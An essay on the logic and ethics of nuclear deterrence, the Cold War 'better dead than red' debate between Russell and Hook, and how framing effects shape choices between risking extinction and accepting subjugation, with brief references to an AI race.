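Even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if the defender's threat is a bluff and loses *D* if the defender carries it out. If the chance of retaliation is *q*, attacking is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qD* on average, while doing nothing is worth zero. Attacking is therefore worse than doing nothing once *q* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *D*). If *G* is 1 and *D* is 99, any chance of retaliation above 1 per cent is enough. Schelling reaches the same threshold in a slightly different form.

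An enemy who is 98 per cent sure that the president would not retaliate should therefore still not attack. The president can deter an attack as long as he might retaliate, even if he doesn't intend to and doesn't prefer death to communism. Kahn similarly wrote that even an enemy who was reasonably certain the United States would not rationally use its power "must" feel some qualms.

The threshold is much higher when retaliation would do less damage. If shelters and missile defences reduced the attacker's loss to 4, the chance of retaliation would have to exceed 20 per cent. The chance of retaliation can also fall below the threshold when the provocation is small. A president who might well retaliate for an attack on New York would be much less likely to destroy the world over one road into Berlin, and the Soviets might estimate the chance of that at one in a thousand. Schelling's slope was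 meant to solve this problem.

The sum is also based on the assumption that an attacker who does nothing will be safe. Suppose the Soviet leaders think there is an even chance that the Americans will strike first, and that this would mean a loss of 98 for them. Doing nothing then means an average loss of 49. If the other figures are unchanged and striking first would prevent the American attack, striking first is the better choice unless the chance of retaliation is above 50 per cent. Kahn warned against making an enemy so anxious that he would choose "a fearful end" over "an endless fear".

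A defender may also do better with a threat it might not carry out. In Schelling's model, a threat may fail for reasons unrelated to its size, for instance because the enemy never understood it. Suppose the chance of this is one in ten, and the defender gains 1 if the threat works and loses 99 if there is a war. A threat the defender is certain to carry out is then worth −9 on average, so making no threat would be better. But the threat is worth making if the chance of carrying it out is between 1 per cent, the minimum needed to deter the enemy, and about 9 per cent.

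### Kavka's paradox

A threat can be worth making even if it would not be worth carrying out. Take again the person who values life under subjugation at 0.9, freedom at 1 and extinction at 0. Suppose that without a nuclear threat, there is a one-in-five chance that an enemy will conquer everyone. With the threat, there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the enemy attacks anyway and the retaliation kills everyone. The expected value is 0.98 without the threat and 0.99 with it, so this person should make the threat. But if the enemy then attacks, this person should submit, because submitting is worth 0.9 and retaliating is worth 0.

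The philosopher Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) is the classic statement of the puzzle in moral terms. In his example, a superpower can prevent nuclear attack, or "nuclear blackmail leading to world domination", only if it really intends to retaliate, because spies would discover a bluff. But it knows that retaliating would be wrong, since this would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

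This contradicts the common belief that if an act is wrong, it is also wrong to intend it. Kavka replies that a deterrent intention is odd because a person forms it hoping never to act on it. It also frightens the enemy whether or not anyone ever fires a missile.

Good and rational people may also be unable to form the intention to retaliate. They know that when the time came they would have conclusive reasons not to, and they can't sincerely plan to do what they expect to reject. To deter the enemy, they would have to either corrupt themselves, becoming people who care more about revenge than about innocent lives, or hand the decision to a vengeful officer or a machine. Kavka compares three people who face the demand to corrupt themselves. One refuses, another succeeds, and the third tries hard and fails. He thinks we are inclined to most admire the one who fails.

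Kavka's argument covers only cases in which the threatened harm is at most roughly equal to the harm the threat prevents. People who think extinction far worse than foreign domination can say that his example is not such a case. They may still favour the threat if it is very likely to work, as the person in the arithmetic does.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny concluded that nuclear deterrence is immoral because it involves an intention to kill the innocent. A government that agreed with him would have to disarm and accept whatever risk of attack or blackmail followed.

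David Gauthier argued in 1984 that retaliating would be rational after all. As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier reasoned that intending to retaliate is rational because it best serves the defender's interests, and that if it is rational to intend an act, it is rational to do it. Brams and Kilgour objected that this makes sense only if the defender has bound himself in advance to carry out the threat. A defender bound in this way no longer chooses whether to retaliate, so his retaliation cannot be a rational choice.

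Gauthier later changed his mind, saying in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) that he sometimes departs significantly from his earlier papers. His new theory approves of keeping promises to cooperate but not of carrying out failed threats (MacIntosh, 2022). This distinction makes sense because people who keep a promise after the other side has kept its own are still better off than if they had never promised, while people who carry out a failed threat are worse off than if they had never made it.

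David Lewis agreed with Kavka that it could be right to intend to retaliate but wrong to do it. He saw no contradiction, because forming the intention and carrying it out are different acts. But *Devil's bargains and the real world* (Lewis, 1984) also calls the paradox "good fun for philosophers" and denies that it has anything to do with real nuclear weapons. After an attack, a president would not know how much of his country was left, which way the winds were blowing or how many missiles the enemy still had. A counterattack might be useless, or it might destroy those missiles and save the survivors. The president would never know that he was choosing between pointless revenge and restraint, so he could intend to do whatever seemed right at the time.

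Lewis thought that this intention would deter the enemy perfectly well, because even a strike confined to missile sites would be dreadful, and an enemy couldn't be sure that an angry president would stop there. The low threshold supports him, since spies who discovered that a president was undecided would still report much more than a 1 per cent chance of retaliation. Lewis is less convincing about what the people in charge really intended. He knew that American war plans included "massive attack options", and he could only hope that nobody meant to use them. He wrote that anyone who did was a danger to mankind and should lose their post at once.

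Lewis's answer also works better for deterring attacks on the defender's own country than attacks on its allies, because a president who did what seemed right might well do nothing if an ally were attacked.

### False alarms

To make the threat believable, both governments kept missiles and bombers ready to launch at short notice, which created a danger of firing on a false alarm. Missiles in fixed launchers are of little use if the enemy destroys them first, so commanders had a reason to fire as soon as a warning came in. In September 1960, Schelling (1960) mentioned hints from Khrushchev and others that seagulls or meteors might look like aircraft or missiles on radar. A few weeks later, a new American radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after detecting the moon rising over Norway. The officers on duty doubted the warning partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

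In November 1979 the live American warning system displayed a training exercise as a large Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

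The most dangerous moment may have come on 27 October 1962, within a day of Castro's letter to Khrushchev. The crews of American destroyers were dropping practice charges to force the Soviet submarine *B-59* to the surface, and did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer aboard the submarine, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov and others calmed him down. Accounts differ on how close he came to firing it.

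Kahn asked people to choose between a force that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war, and a force that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack. Most chose the second. Missile submarines reduce this trade-off because an enemy can't easily find them, so a government that relies on them can wait days before deciding whether to fire. Britain's letters are written on the assumption that it will wait.

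### Deterrence or luck?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. According to the National Security Archive, Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who advised the government on arms control, said in 1967 that mutual deterrence was an "unpleasant code by which to live" but had worked. McNamara was less sure by the end of his life, saying in the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War* that luck had prevented a nuclear war over Cuba.

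The long peace is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 77 years ago. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 in 1,000 every year since then, the chance of avoiding one would have been 93 per cent. At ten times that risk, or 1 in 100 a year, it would still have been 46 per cent. The record does count against much higher risks, since at 5 per cent a year the chance of avoiding war would have been only about 2 per cent.

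The false alarms don't settle the dispute either. Optimists point out that someone caught every one, as should happen in a well-designed system. Pessimists reply that in 1983, when a satellite mistook sunlight for missiles, the safeguard was largely one man's judgement, and another officer might have passed the warning on. Both sides may be right about different dangers, because a threat can discourage a deliberate attack but can't prevent a false alarm.

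The political scientist John Mueller doubts that either deterrence or luck explains much of why the two superpowers never fought each other. He argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War and their general satisfaction with what they already had would probably have kept them from fighting even without nuclear weapons. If he is right, they risked an accidental war for very little added protection against a deliberate one.

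## Can it be reasonable to prefer extinction to subjugation?

During the Cold War, some people seemed to sincerely prefer extinction to subjugation, although nuclear deterrence does not depend on anyone having this preference. In 1958 two well-known philosophers argued in public about whether the preference made sense, and one of them later gave a misleading account of the other's position.

### Russell and Hook

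Bertrand Russell thought communist domination would be a lesser evil than extinction if there was no third possibility. *Nuclear Threat and Soviet Russia*, a Christianity Today article hostile to his view, cites *Time*'s summary that he thought nuclear disarmament would probably bring communist domination, but preferred that to the prospect of nuclear war.

Sidney Hook had written sympathetically about Marx before becoming a prominent anti-communist. He set out his own policy in *The New Leader* on 7 April 1958, and the editor wrote to Russell about it three days later, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 6733* (2004). In July the magazine printed Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's answer, "Bertrand Russell Retreats", according to another entry in the archives.

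Russell recalled in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that Hook so dreaded the thought of Russia ruling the world that he believed it would be "better the human race should cease to exist". It would be odd for Hook to have defended that opinion in his April article, which he titled "Foreign Policy for Survival".

It also fits badly with what Hook wrote a few years later for *The Cold War and the West*, a symposium in the magazine *Partisan Review*. Hook (1962) called the view that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender "patently absurd". He thought the balance of terror might continue until both sides disarmed under controls. He said he had explained in his debates with Russell why he was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the free world was prepared to fight one. He rejected preventive war, and he thought it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that a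 nuclear war would destroy all life.

Hook was therefore defending a threat and accepting some risk that the West would have to carry it out. He expected the threat to prevent both war and surrender. Russell summarized this as a preference for extinction, which is a much stranger position.

Russell had some basis for it, though. Hook thought it could be right to resist even if nobody could be certain that anyone would survive, and he despised the idea of survival whatever the moral sacrifice. Someone with these views might choose extinction if the threat failed and a war really would kill everyone, but they might equally surrender. Hook's case against Russell did not depend on which they would choose.

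Hook also reminded readers that when only the West had atomic bombs, Russell had wanted it to threaten the Kremlin with them. But Russell's two positions are easier to reconcile than Hook implied with this jibe, because threatening an enemy who has no bombs, though ruthless, carries little risk of human extinction.

The critic Irving Howe (1962), writing in the same symposium, dismissed both slogans. He thought people might conceivably have to choose between nuclear war and surrender, but saw no point in deciding in advance while they still had other options. But if the choice is conceivable, it is still worth knowing whether the arguments for extinction are sound.

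### Are some lives worse than no life?

Irving Kristol, the American co-editor of the magazine *Encounter*, asked in 1958 whether some worlds might be so bad that having no world would be better. *The Quick and the Dead*, an editorial in the ethics and foreign affairs journal *Worldview*, quotes the question and answers that no world could be that bad.

That answer is too quick. Many people think a short life of constant agony is worse than no life, and families sometimes ask doctors to stop treatment for this reason. If a tyrant were going to torture everyone on earth forever, it would be better if nobody were alive. Such a life has a negative value in the arithmetic used earlier.

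Hook pointed out that some of his opponents contradicted themselves. They said that life under any conditions is better than non-existence, but they also warned that the survivors of a nuclear war would envy the dead, which implies that some lives are worse than non-existence.

The best reply to Kristol is that life under actual tyrannies has not been like this for most people. At their largest, in the early 1950s, Soviet labour camps and colonies held about 2.5 million people out of a population of more than 180 million. For many prisoners, life there may well have been worse than not being alive. Outside the camps, people who feared the police still married, had children and queued for books. Killing everyone to end the prisoners' suffering would also have killed the many prisoners who lived to be released after Stalin's death.

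Slavery is a harder case. Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish political philosopher who had fled the Nazis, also contributed to *The Cold War and the West*. Arendt (1962) traced the slogan "better dead than red" to an ancient conviction that slaves are not human, and that people who lose their freedom therefore lose their human nature too. She did not take servitude lightly, but she doubted that anybody still believed this, least of all the liberals who were reviving the slogan.

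Some people who have been slaves have said they would rather die. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from Maryland in 1838, wrote in his *Narrative* (1845) that in planning an earlier escape, he and his friends did more than Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary famous for "Give me liberty, or give me death!" Henry owned dozens of slaves. Douglass expected almost certain death if the plan failed, and wrote that he would "prefer death to hopeless bondage". The word "hopeless" matters, because elsewhere in the book he says he would have killed himself if he had not hoped to be free.

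In *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861), Harriet Jacobs recalls sometimes wishing that her son would die in infancy, because he too was a slave. When he fell ill, she prayed for his life more earnestly than she had ever prayed for his death. In the same passage she writes that death is better than slavery. She later hid for nearly seven years in a crawl space under a roof, partly to stay near her children.

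In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to Guadeloupe, where France had abolished slavery eight years before. Louis Delgrès, an officer who led the resistance, blew himself up with several hundred followers instead of surrendering. The French then restored slavery on the island and did not abolish it again until 1848. Delgrès has a memorial in the Panthéon in Paris. He would deserve it much less if he had blown up the whole island, because many of the people who live there now are descended from those who were enslaved a second time.

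The survival and growth of enslaved populations are poor evidence of what enslaved people wanted. Most neither killed themselves nor took up arms, and in the United States their number grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, mainly through births. But owners profited from births and often forced them, and slave-ship captains hung nets along the sides of their ships to stop captives from jumping. People also stayed alive for the sake of relatives, and we have no memoirs from those who did kill themselves.

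This evidence suggests that many people found reasons to go on living in conditions that free people said they would never accept, though it doesn't show that slavery was bearable. It also gives outsiders good reason to hesitate before deciding for other people that their lives would not be worth living.

### Can the subjugated recover?

Even a life that is not worth living in itself might be worth enduring for what comes later. Russell (1961) argued in *Has Man a Future?* that people had eventually reformed or overthrown the dreadful tyrannies of the past. He applied this argument equally to fanatics who would choose extinction over a communist victory and to those who would choose it over an anti-communist one, writing that neither system "can be built upon a world of corpses".

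In his dispute with Hook, Russell appealed to hope, arguing that Genghis Khan was horrible but his grandson Kublai Khan was admirable. Russell conceded that Hook could have found plenty of examples on the other side, and that his own appeal was "not a logical argument".

Hook thought that a world dictatorship with nuclear weapons would be much harder to overthrow. He pointed out that resistance movements under Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or still fighting him. He thought a communist state would also set up a fake underground to catch rebels. If a real one survived, the government could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered it. Hook imagined people then telling the rebels that true heroism meant giving themselves up to save the women and children.

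The German philosopher Karl Jaspers knew how much liberation could depend on outsiders. His wife was Jewish, and the couple stayed in Nazi Germany with poison ready in case the police came for her. American troops reached Heidelberg about two weeks before the date set for her deportation. In *The Question of German Guilt* (quoted in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*), Jaspers wrote that if the English-speaking countries fell to dictatorship too, there would "no longer be an outside, nor a liberation".

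In his later book on the atom bomb, Jaspers compared the bomb, which threatened to end human life, with totalitarian rule, which threatened to end everything that makes life worth living. Extinction would be permanent, but Jaspers had written in 1945 that man "cannot be forever enslaved", even if that was a very distant comfort. He wanted to avoid both outcomes. According to Andren, he thought that human beings would most likely exterminate themselves, but saw a way out in binding treaties and shared institutions that limited what states could do.

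The Soviet Union broke up 33 years after Russell and Hook's debate, so it would have been wrong to treat Soviet rule as permanent. Hook himself had called it the West's "best hope" that people in communist countries would one day free themselves. But the collapse happened in a world with rich and free countries outside Soviet control, so it does not refute Hook's point about a ruler with no rivals. AI might strengthen such a ruler further.

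If life under a tyrant is still better than nothing, survival is the better choice even with no hope of freedom. If that life is worse than nothing, the chance of eventual freedom must be high enough to make up for it. Suppose a year of freedom is worth 1, a year under the tyrant is worth −*b*, and the chance that people will eventually free themselves is *c*. If the wait for freedom is short compared with the time that follows, each later year is worth *c* − (1 − *c*)*b* on average. This is above zero, and so better than extinction, when *c* is greater than *b*/(1 + *b*).

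Someone who thinks tyranny is slightly worse than nothing, with *b* at 0.1, should therefore choose survival if the chance of recovery is above 9 per cent. If a year of tyranny is as bad as a year of freedom is good, the chance must be above 50 per cent to justify choosing survival. Russell's argument is strong against people who think of subjugation as miserable, but weaker against someone who expects a world of torture chambers with little prospect of escape.

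A person making the choice could be wrong about all of these numbers. If people choose extinction because they were too pessimistic, nobody can correct the mistake, whereas if they submit and find life under the tyrant worse than they feared, some of them may be able to rebel, escape or at least end their own lives.

### Freedom, faith and martyrdom

A different argument is that life gets its worth from what people live for. If freedom or faith makes life worth having, people who give up their freedom or faith to stay alive have kept the less valuable thing. People who die for a cause seem to agree, and most of us admire them.

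H. H. Lippincott, a retired American naval chaplain writing in Christianity Today, took this argument further than most. He asked whether the martyrs, who could have stayed alive, had been "inexpedient fools". He admitted that loyalty to moral principles might mean the extinction of the human race. He called that thought monstrous, but found submission to evil even more so. He thought that if all consciousness was about to disappear, it would be nobler "to 'go out' like moral men" than to end as voluntary slaves.

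His appeal to the martyrs works well for one person or a group of volunteers, but not for humanity. A Christian martyr accepts death at someone else's hands and does not kill other people. The early church was wary even of people who volunteered for martyrdom. The second-century *Martyrdom of Polycarp* tells of Quintus, who gave himself up to the Romans and persuaded others to do the same, then lost his nerve when he saw the wild beasts. It says that Christians do not praise people who hand themselves over.

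"Martyr" comes from the Greek word for a witness, and a witness needs somebody to tell, but extinction would leave nobody. Kristol quoted a psalm, "The dead praise not the Lord", to show that the dead do not care how they died. The psalm is a stronger argument against his position, since extinction would also end all praise of God.

Faith can survive under a government that tries to stamp it out. Japan's rulers banned Christianity in 1614 and killed many believers. Others stepped on holy images when officials told them to, and secretly taught the prayers to their children. They had no priests for about two centuries. In 1865 a group of their descendants walked into a new church the French had built for foreigners in Nagasaki and told the priest they shared his faith. In August 1945 an American atomic bomb exploded over their district and killed about 8,500 of its 12,000 Catholics.

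A nuclear war would also be a strange way to protect freedom. Russell pointed out that Patrick Henry's death could have helped bring about the liberty he wanted. After a nuclear war, the survivors might be scattered bands of plunderers or, at best, the subjects of strict governments that rationed everything. Russell noted that even Herman Kahn, who would justify such a war in some circumstances, expected it to lead to "disaster socialism".

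The novelist Mary McCarthy thought the ordinary man would prefer a harsh life under communism to death in a nuclear war. McCarthy (1962) argued that he would prefer it even more strongly if he took politics seriously, because while he lived he could agitate, get arrested and go to Siberia, and if the authorities eventually shot him, his death would have some meaning. She thought nuclear war was a much greater danger than a communist takeover, but she was not recommending surrender.

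Some of Hook's opponents argued that ideals have no meaning unless somebody will survive to hold them. Hook replied that on this view, passengers on a sinking ship could behave like beasts in the rush for the lifeboats once everyone seemed certain to drown. He was right about that, but his reply also counts against choosing extinction. If right and wrong still apply when nobody will survive, it would still be wrong to kill everyone.

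Valuing freedom highly can justify a large risk of death, but by the earlier arithmetic it does not justify certain extinction unless unfree lives are worth less than nothing.

### Aggressors, the dead and accomplices

Giving in to a threat can encourage more threats. Hook called it "criminal folly" to announce that the West would disarm alone even if this meant communism everywhere, because the Kremlin would then have no reason to accept controls on its own weapons. He also doubted that surrender would keep people alive, because Russia and China might come into conflict once both had nuclear weapons, and everyone could end up "both Red and Dead". The two countries fought on their border in 1969, though without using nuclear weapons.

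This is a good argument for looking willing to resist, but a poor one for destroying the world after the threat has failed, since there will be no later aggressors to deter. Anyone who accepts the argument still faces Kavka's paradox.

Hook also thought surrender would betray the people who had died fighting Hitler. He imagined them asking why, if fear of nuclear war justifies giving in to a dictator, they had been expected to die fighting evils that those who would surrender find tolerable. He thought that praising their war while recommending surrender to the Kremlin would "mock the dead".

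The dead could reasonably be angry, but it is hard to believe many of them would want their grandchildren killed to make up for it. McCarthy pointed out that most of the conscripts and bombed civilians of the Second World War had probably not meant to die for liberty. Their deaths still served a purpose, because the Nazis fell and the concentration camps closed. A later surrender would not undo that, but a war that killed everyone would destroy most of what they had saved.

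The argument about complicity is harder to dismiss. Conquerors usually rely on the people they conquer to carry out some of the repression. In July 1942 French police, on German orders, arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris, and few of those deported came back. People who submit may have to police each other, and they may not know beforehand what they will do to stay alive. Hook's entry in *Who's Who*, reprinted in *Sidney Hook (1902–1989)*, states that people who put survival above everything else will betray anyone. The ultimatum Hook imagines also ends with a community handing over its own rebels.

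It can be admirable to die rather than take part in such crimes. Some French policemen warned families before the arrests, and others could have resigned. But a policeman who blew up Paris to avoid becoming an accomplice would have killed the people he was refusing to arrest. Extinction would likewise kill the victims of future crimes along with the people who might have committed them. The argument might justify a group's death if every member freely agreed to it. A whole country could not meet this condition, if only because it contains children.

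### Who may choose for everyone?

By the late 1950s Arendt had stated the simplest objection to choosing extinction. According to Worldview's *To the Summit—Reluctantly*, she said that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself, but not for the whole human race. In 1962 she added that people who risk their own lives usually do so for their country and for those who come after them. A war that destroyed the human species would leave no country and no later generations.

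Arendt suspected that people on both sides did not quite mean what they said. She thought that those who said "better dead than red" privately believed that the losses might be smaller than feared and that civilisation would survive, while those who said "better red than dead" believed that slavery would not be so bad. She called both attitudes "reckless optimism" and accused the second group of forgetting the extermination camps. American surveys from the early 1960s fit her view of the first group, since most people expected the country to rebuild after an attack.

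Russell was especially concerned about neutral countries. He asked how some people's dislike of communism could give them a right to kill vast numbers of people in India and Africa "who wish only to be let alone". The objection also applies within a country where most people would rather fight. The 6 per cent of Americans who told Gallup in 1961 that they would choose communist rule represented several million adults, and the poll did not include children.

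Later generations could not consent either, though it is less clear that this wrongs them, because people who never exist cannot complain. The philosopher Derek Parfit nevertheless argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent of people, because the survivors might rebuild and human history could go on for a very long time. Someone who rejects this argument should still object to killing the billions of people already alive.

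Surrender also affects people who have not agreed to it. If the United States had let the Soviet Union rule the world, Indians would have lost their democracy, and their children would have been born under a dictatorship. Lippincott thought nothing could be more cruel to posterity. But children born under a dictatorship can at least form their own opinion of the surrender, and some may be able to reverse it.

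A rule against imposing any risk without consent would be impossible to follow. Airlines impose a small risk on everyone who lives under a flight path. In the Cold War, arming and disarming both exposed neutral countries to risks, though different ones. Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West*, probably the sociologist Dennis Wrong, thought that phrases about dying on one's feet were "terrifyingly inappropriate" to a war that would kill millions in seconds. But he saw that refusing ever to fight such a war would not remove the danger. Governments still had to weigh the risk of nuclear war against the risk of communist expansion.

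A leader weighing those risks should consider more than his own feelings about freedom. A president who would rather die than live under communism could reasonably volunteer for a hopeless battle. But if his policy puts Indian farmers at risk, his decision should depend on how bad communist rule would be for them, and most of them would probably rather live under it than die.

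## How does the way the choice is put change the answer?

Leaders usually hear about these risks from advisers, whose wording may affect what they decide. Psychologists have found that many people reverse a choice about hundreds of lives when the same options are described differently.

### A certain loss against a gamble

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that a disease was about to kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72 per cent chose the certain rescue.

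Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. This time 78 per cent chose the gamble, although saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die. *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (1980) describes an earlier run in which 87 per cent chose the gamble. The two psychologists saw the same reversal among university teachers and doctors.

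Their explanation is prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose between risks. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point they take for granted, and that each further loss hurts a little less than the one before. Someone facing a certain loss of 50 is therefore tempted to take a gamble that would lose either 100 or nothing, because the second 50 would hurt less than the first.

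Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the size of this effect from the choices of 25 graduate students. For the typical student, a loss of *x* felt like −2.25 × *x*^0.88. A sure loss of 50 feels like −70. A loss of 100 feels like −129, so an even chance of losing 100 or nothing feels like −65. The gamble seems better, although the average loss is the same. The 2.25 means that losses weigh more than twice as much as gains, but it doesn't affect this comparison because neither option offers a gain.

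The same shift should occur if subjugation is presented as certain and extinction as a risk. Take someone who values life under subjugation at 0.5, halfway between extinction and freedom. An even chance of extinction or freedom is, on average, exactly as bad for them as certain subjugation. The formula predicts that they will take this gamble and would accept a risk of extinction of up to 54 per cent.

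Another part of prospect theory can cancel this effect. People tend to give small chances too much weight and large chances too little. The students' choices favoured taking the risk 87 per cent of the time when a loss was at least 50 per cent likely, but were cautious 80 per cent of the time when it was no more than 10 per cent likely. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept to escape certain subjugation, calculated by simple averages, by the students' formula without their weighting of chances, and by the same formula with that weighting.

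| Value of life under subjugation | By averages | Formula without weighting | Formula with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 13% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 54% | 64% |

On these figures, presenting subjugation as certain makes people too willing to risk extinction only if they already think subjugation would destroy more than about a quarter of the value of a free life. People who think it would destroy less become too cautious. But the formula comes from bets of up to $400, and Tversky and Kahneman expected caution about unlikely losses only "provided the outcomes are not extreme". Extinction is extreme, so the table is only an illustration.

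Nobody in the AI debate faces certain subjugation, but it is easy to make subjugation sound certain. Tversky and Kahneman also asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting an epidemic. Most people preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 100 lives to a certain loss of 75. When both chances were ten times smaller, most people switched to preferring a 10 per cent chance of losing 75 lives over an 8 per cent chance of losing 100. Tversky and Kahneman then described these smaller chances in two steps. There was a one-in-ten chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and if it did, one programme would lose 75 lives for certain while the other had an 80 per cent chance of losing 100. People went back to preferring the programme that might lose 100 lives, as if they already knew that the virus was to blame.

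Senator Banks's prediction that the Chinese will "dominate us" if they win the AI race has the same two steps. A listener who forgets the "if" will weigh the dangers of racing against subjugation as if it were certain. If the real chance of subjugation is one in five, he may accept five times as much risk of extinction as his own values justify.

An adviser could use the same methods to argue for compromise. He could tell the president that submitting is certain to save eight billion lives, which makes submission sound like a gain, or he could describe the conflict itself as the loss. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, a study of Israeli opinion, found that non-religious Israelis could become more open to compromise when they heard that continued conflict threatened their democracy.

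The students who read about the disease all had the same programmes to choose from, so the wording should have made no difference. A person who would rather risk extinction than accept certain subjugation isn't necessarily making a mistake, because losing freedom and losing lives are different things. But if that person changes their mind when told about the eight billion people, their first answer probably wasn't a settled preference.

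### Values that are not for sale

Prospect theory still assumes that people can place every outcome on a single scale. But some people refuse to do this for what psychologists call sacred values, such as holy land, which they will not trade for any amount of money or comfort.

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Forty-six per cent of the settlers believed that Jews must never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. Fifty-four per cent of the students took the same view of Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return. The researchers called these people moral absolutists. The others also opposed compromise, but did not rule it out if the benefit was great enough.

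Each participant then read one of three versions of a peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version asked settlers to accept that Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank. The second version added that the United States would pay Israel a billion dollars a year for a hundred years. In the third, instead of the money, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

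The material offers made the ordinary opponents less hostile but made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. Symbolic sacrifices by the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among settlers, such a sacrifice cut the odds of intense support for a violent response by three-quarters, even though it did not make people more confident the deal would work.

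If the absolutists' reaction carries over to subjugation, a conqueror's promise of prosperity could backfire. Someone who regards national freedom as sacred may see the promise as a bribe and resist harder, even though it offers a better life under the conqueror's rule.

This resistance to bribes does not amount to a preference for extinction. Ginges and colleagues point out that people can trade one sacred value against another. Most people would refuse to sell their children's lives, and extinction would kill their children along with everyone else in their nation and faith. The participants were also judging imaginary deals, so they lost nothing by rejecting them.

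Other evidence suggests that people weigh costs less carefully when something sacred is at stake. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* reports brain scans of supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona. When they rated their willingness to fight and die for sacred values, they showed less activity in areas that earlier research had linked to calculating costs. This is suggestive, but lower activity in these areas does not prove that a person ignored the costs. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, a study of young Israeli Jews, found that support for violence had more to do with justice and meaning than with whether the violence would help.

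Scott Atran, one of the researchers behind the peace-deal experiments, thinks that sacred values explain why some countries fight on when they expect to lose. His example in *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) is Britain in late May 1940, when the military expected to rescue no more than 50,000 troops from Dunkirk. Winston Churchill told government officials that the island's story should end only when every one of them was "choking in his own blood".

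Atran acknowledges a more practical explanation, that the British could not trust Hitler to keep a bargain. Churchill was also not talking about extinction. A week later he told Parliament that the Empire overseas would carry on the struggle even if the island were subjugated.

### How bad do people think extinction would be?

Most people have had little reason to think about how bad extinction would be, and their answers are easy to change. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. In the first study, 78 per cent of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad.

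The main experiments were based on Parfit's argument that killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Only 23 per cent of the British and 19 per cent of the Americans chose the difference between the second and third. Most people were apparently comparing the number of deaths, which makes the first difference four times as large.

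A little extra text changed many of these answers. Reminding people that survivors of a catastrophe could recover and have a long future raised the share who chose the second difference to 50 per cent in Britain and 39 per cent in the United States. Describing that future as long and extremely happy raised it to 77 and 67 per cent. Even without a reminder, more people chose the second difference when the victims were zebras (44 and 35 per cent) than when they were humans, perhaps because they felt less for the individual animals.

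People who count only deaths leave out most of what extinction would destroy, so they may be too willing to risk it. But they may also underrate subjugation, which is so bad partly because it would last for generations. The experiments do not show which mistake is larger.

None of the versions described a bad future. In the first study, people who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. The prospect of lasting tyranny would probably make extinction look less bad to some people, but this is a guess, because the researchers did not ask about it.

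*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of how much priority 2,147 people in the United States and China give to preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be around 30 per cent for prevention to be the highest priority. Participants wanted society to spend much more on prevention but saw it as one important issue among several, and reasoned arguments did little to change that view.

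By that standard, an American voter could accept Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent and still think that competition with China matters more. But people probably had not worked out that their threshold, a 29 per cent chance of killing eight billion people, means more than two billion deaths on average.

### States worse than death

People who have never experienced subjugation find it hard to judge how bad it would be. Health researchers have a similar problem, because they often ask healthy people to rate illnesses they have never had. The researchers' scale puts death at 0 and full health at 1, so a state rated below 0 is considered worse than death.

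One common questionnaire covers five aspects of health, such as pain and mobility, each at three levels, giving 243 possible states. To rate them for Britain, researchers asked roughly 3,000 members of the public to imagine some of these states. If a person said a state was worse than dying immediately, the researchers offered a mix of time in that state and time in perfect health, and adjusted it until the person could not decide between the mix and immediate death.

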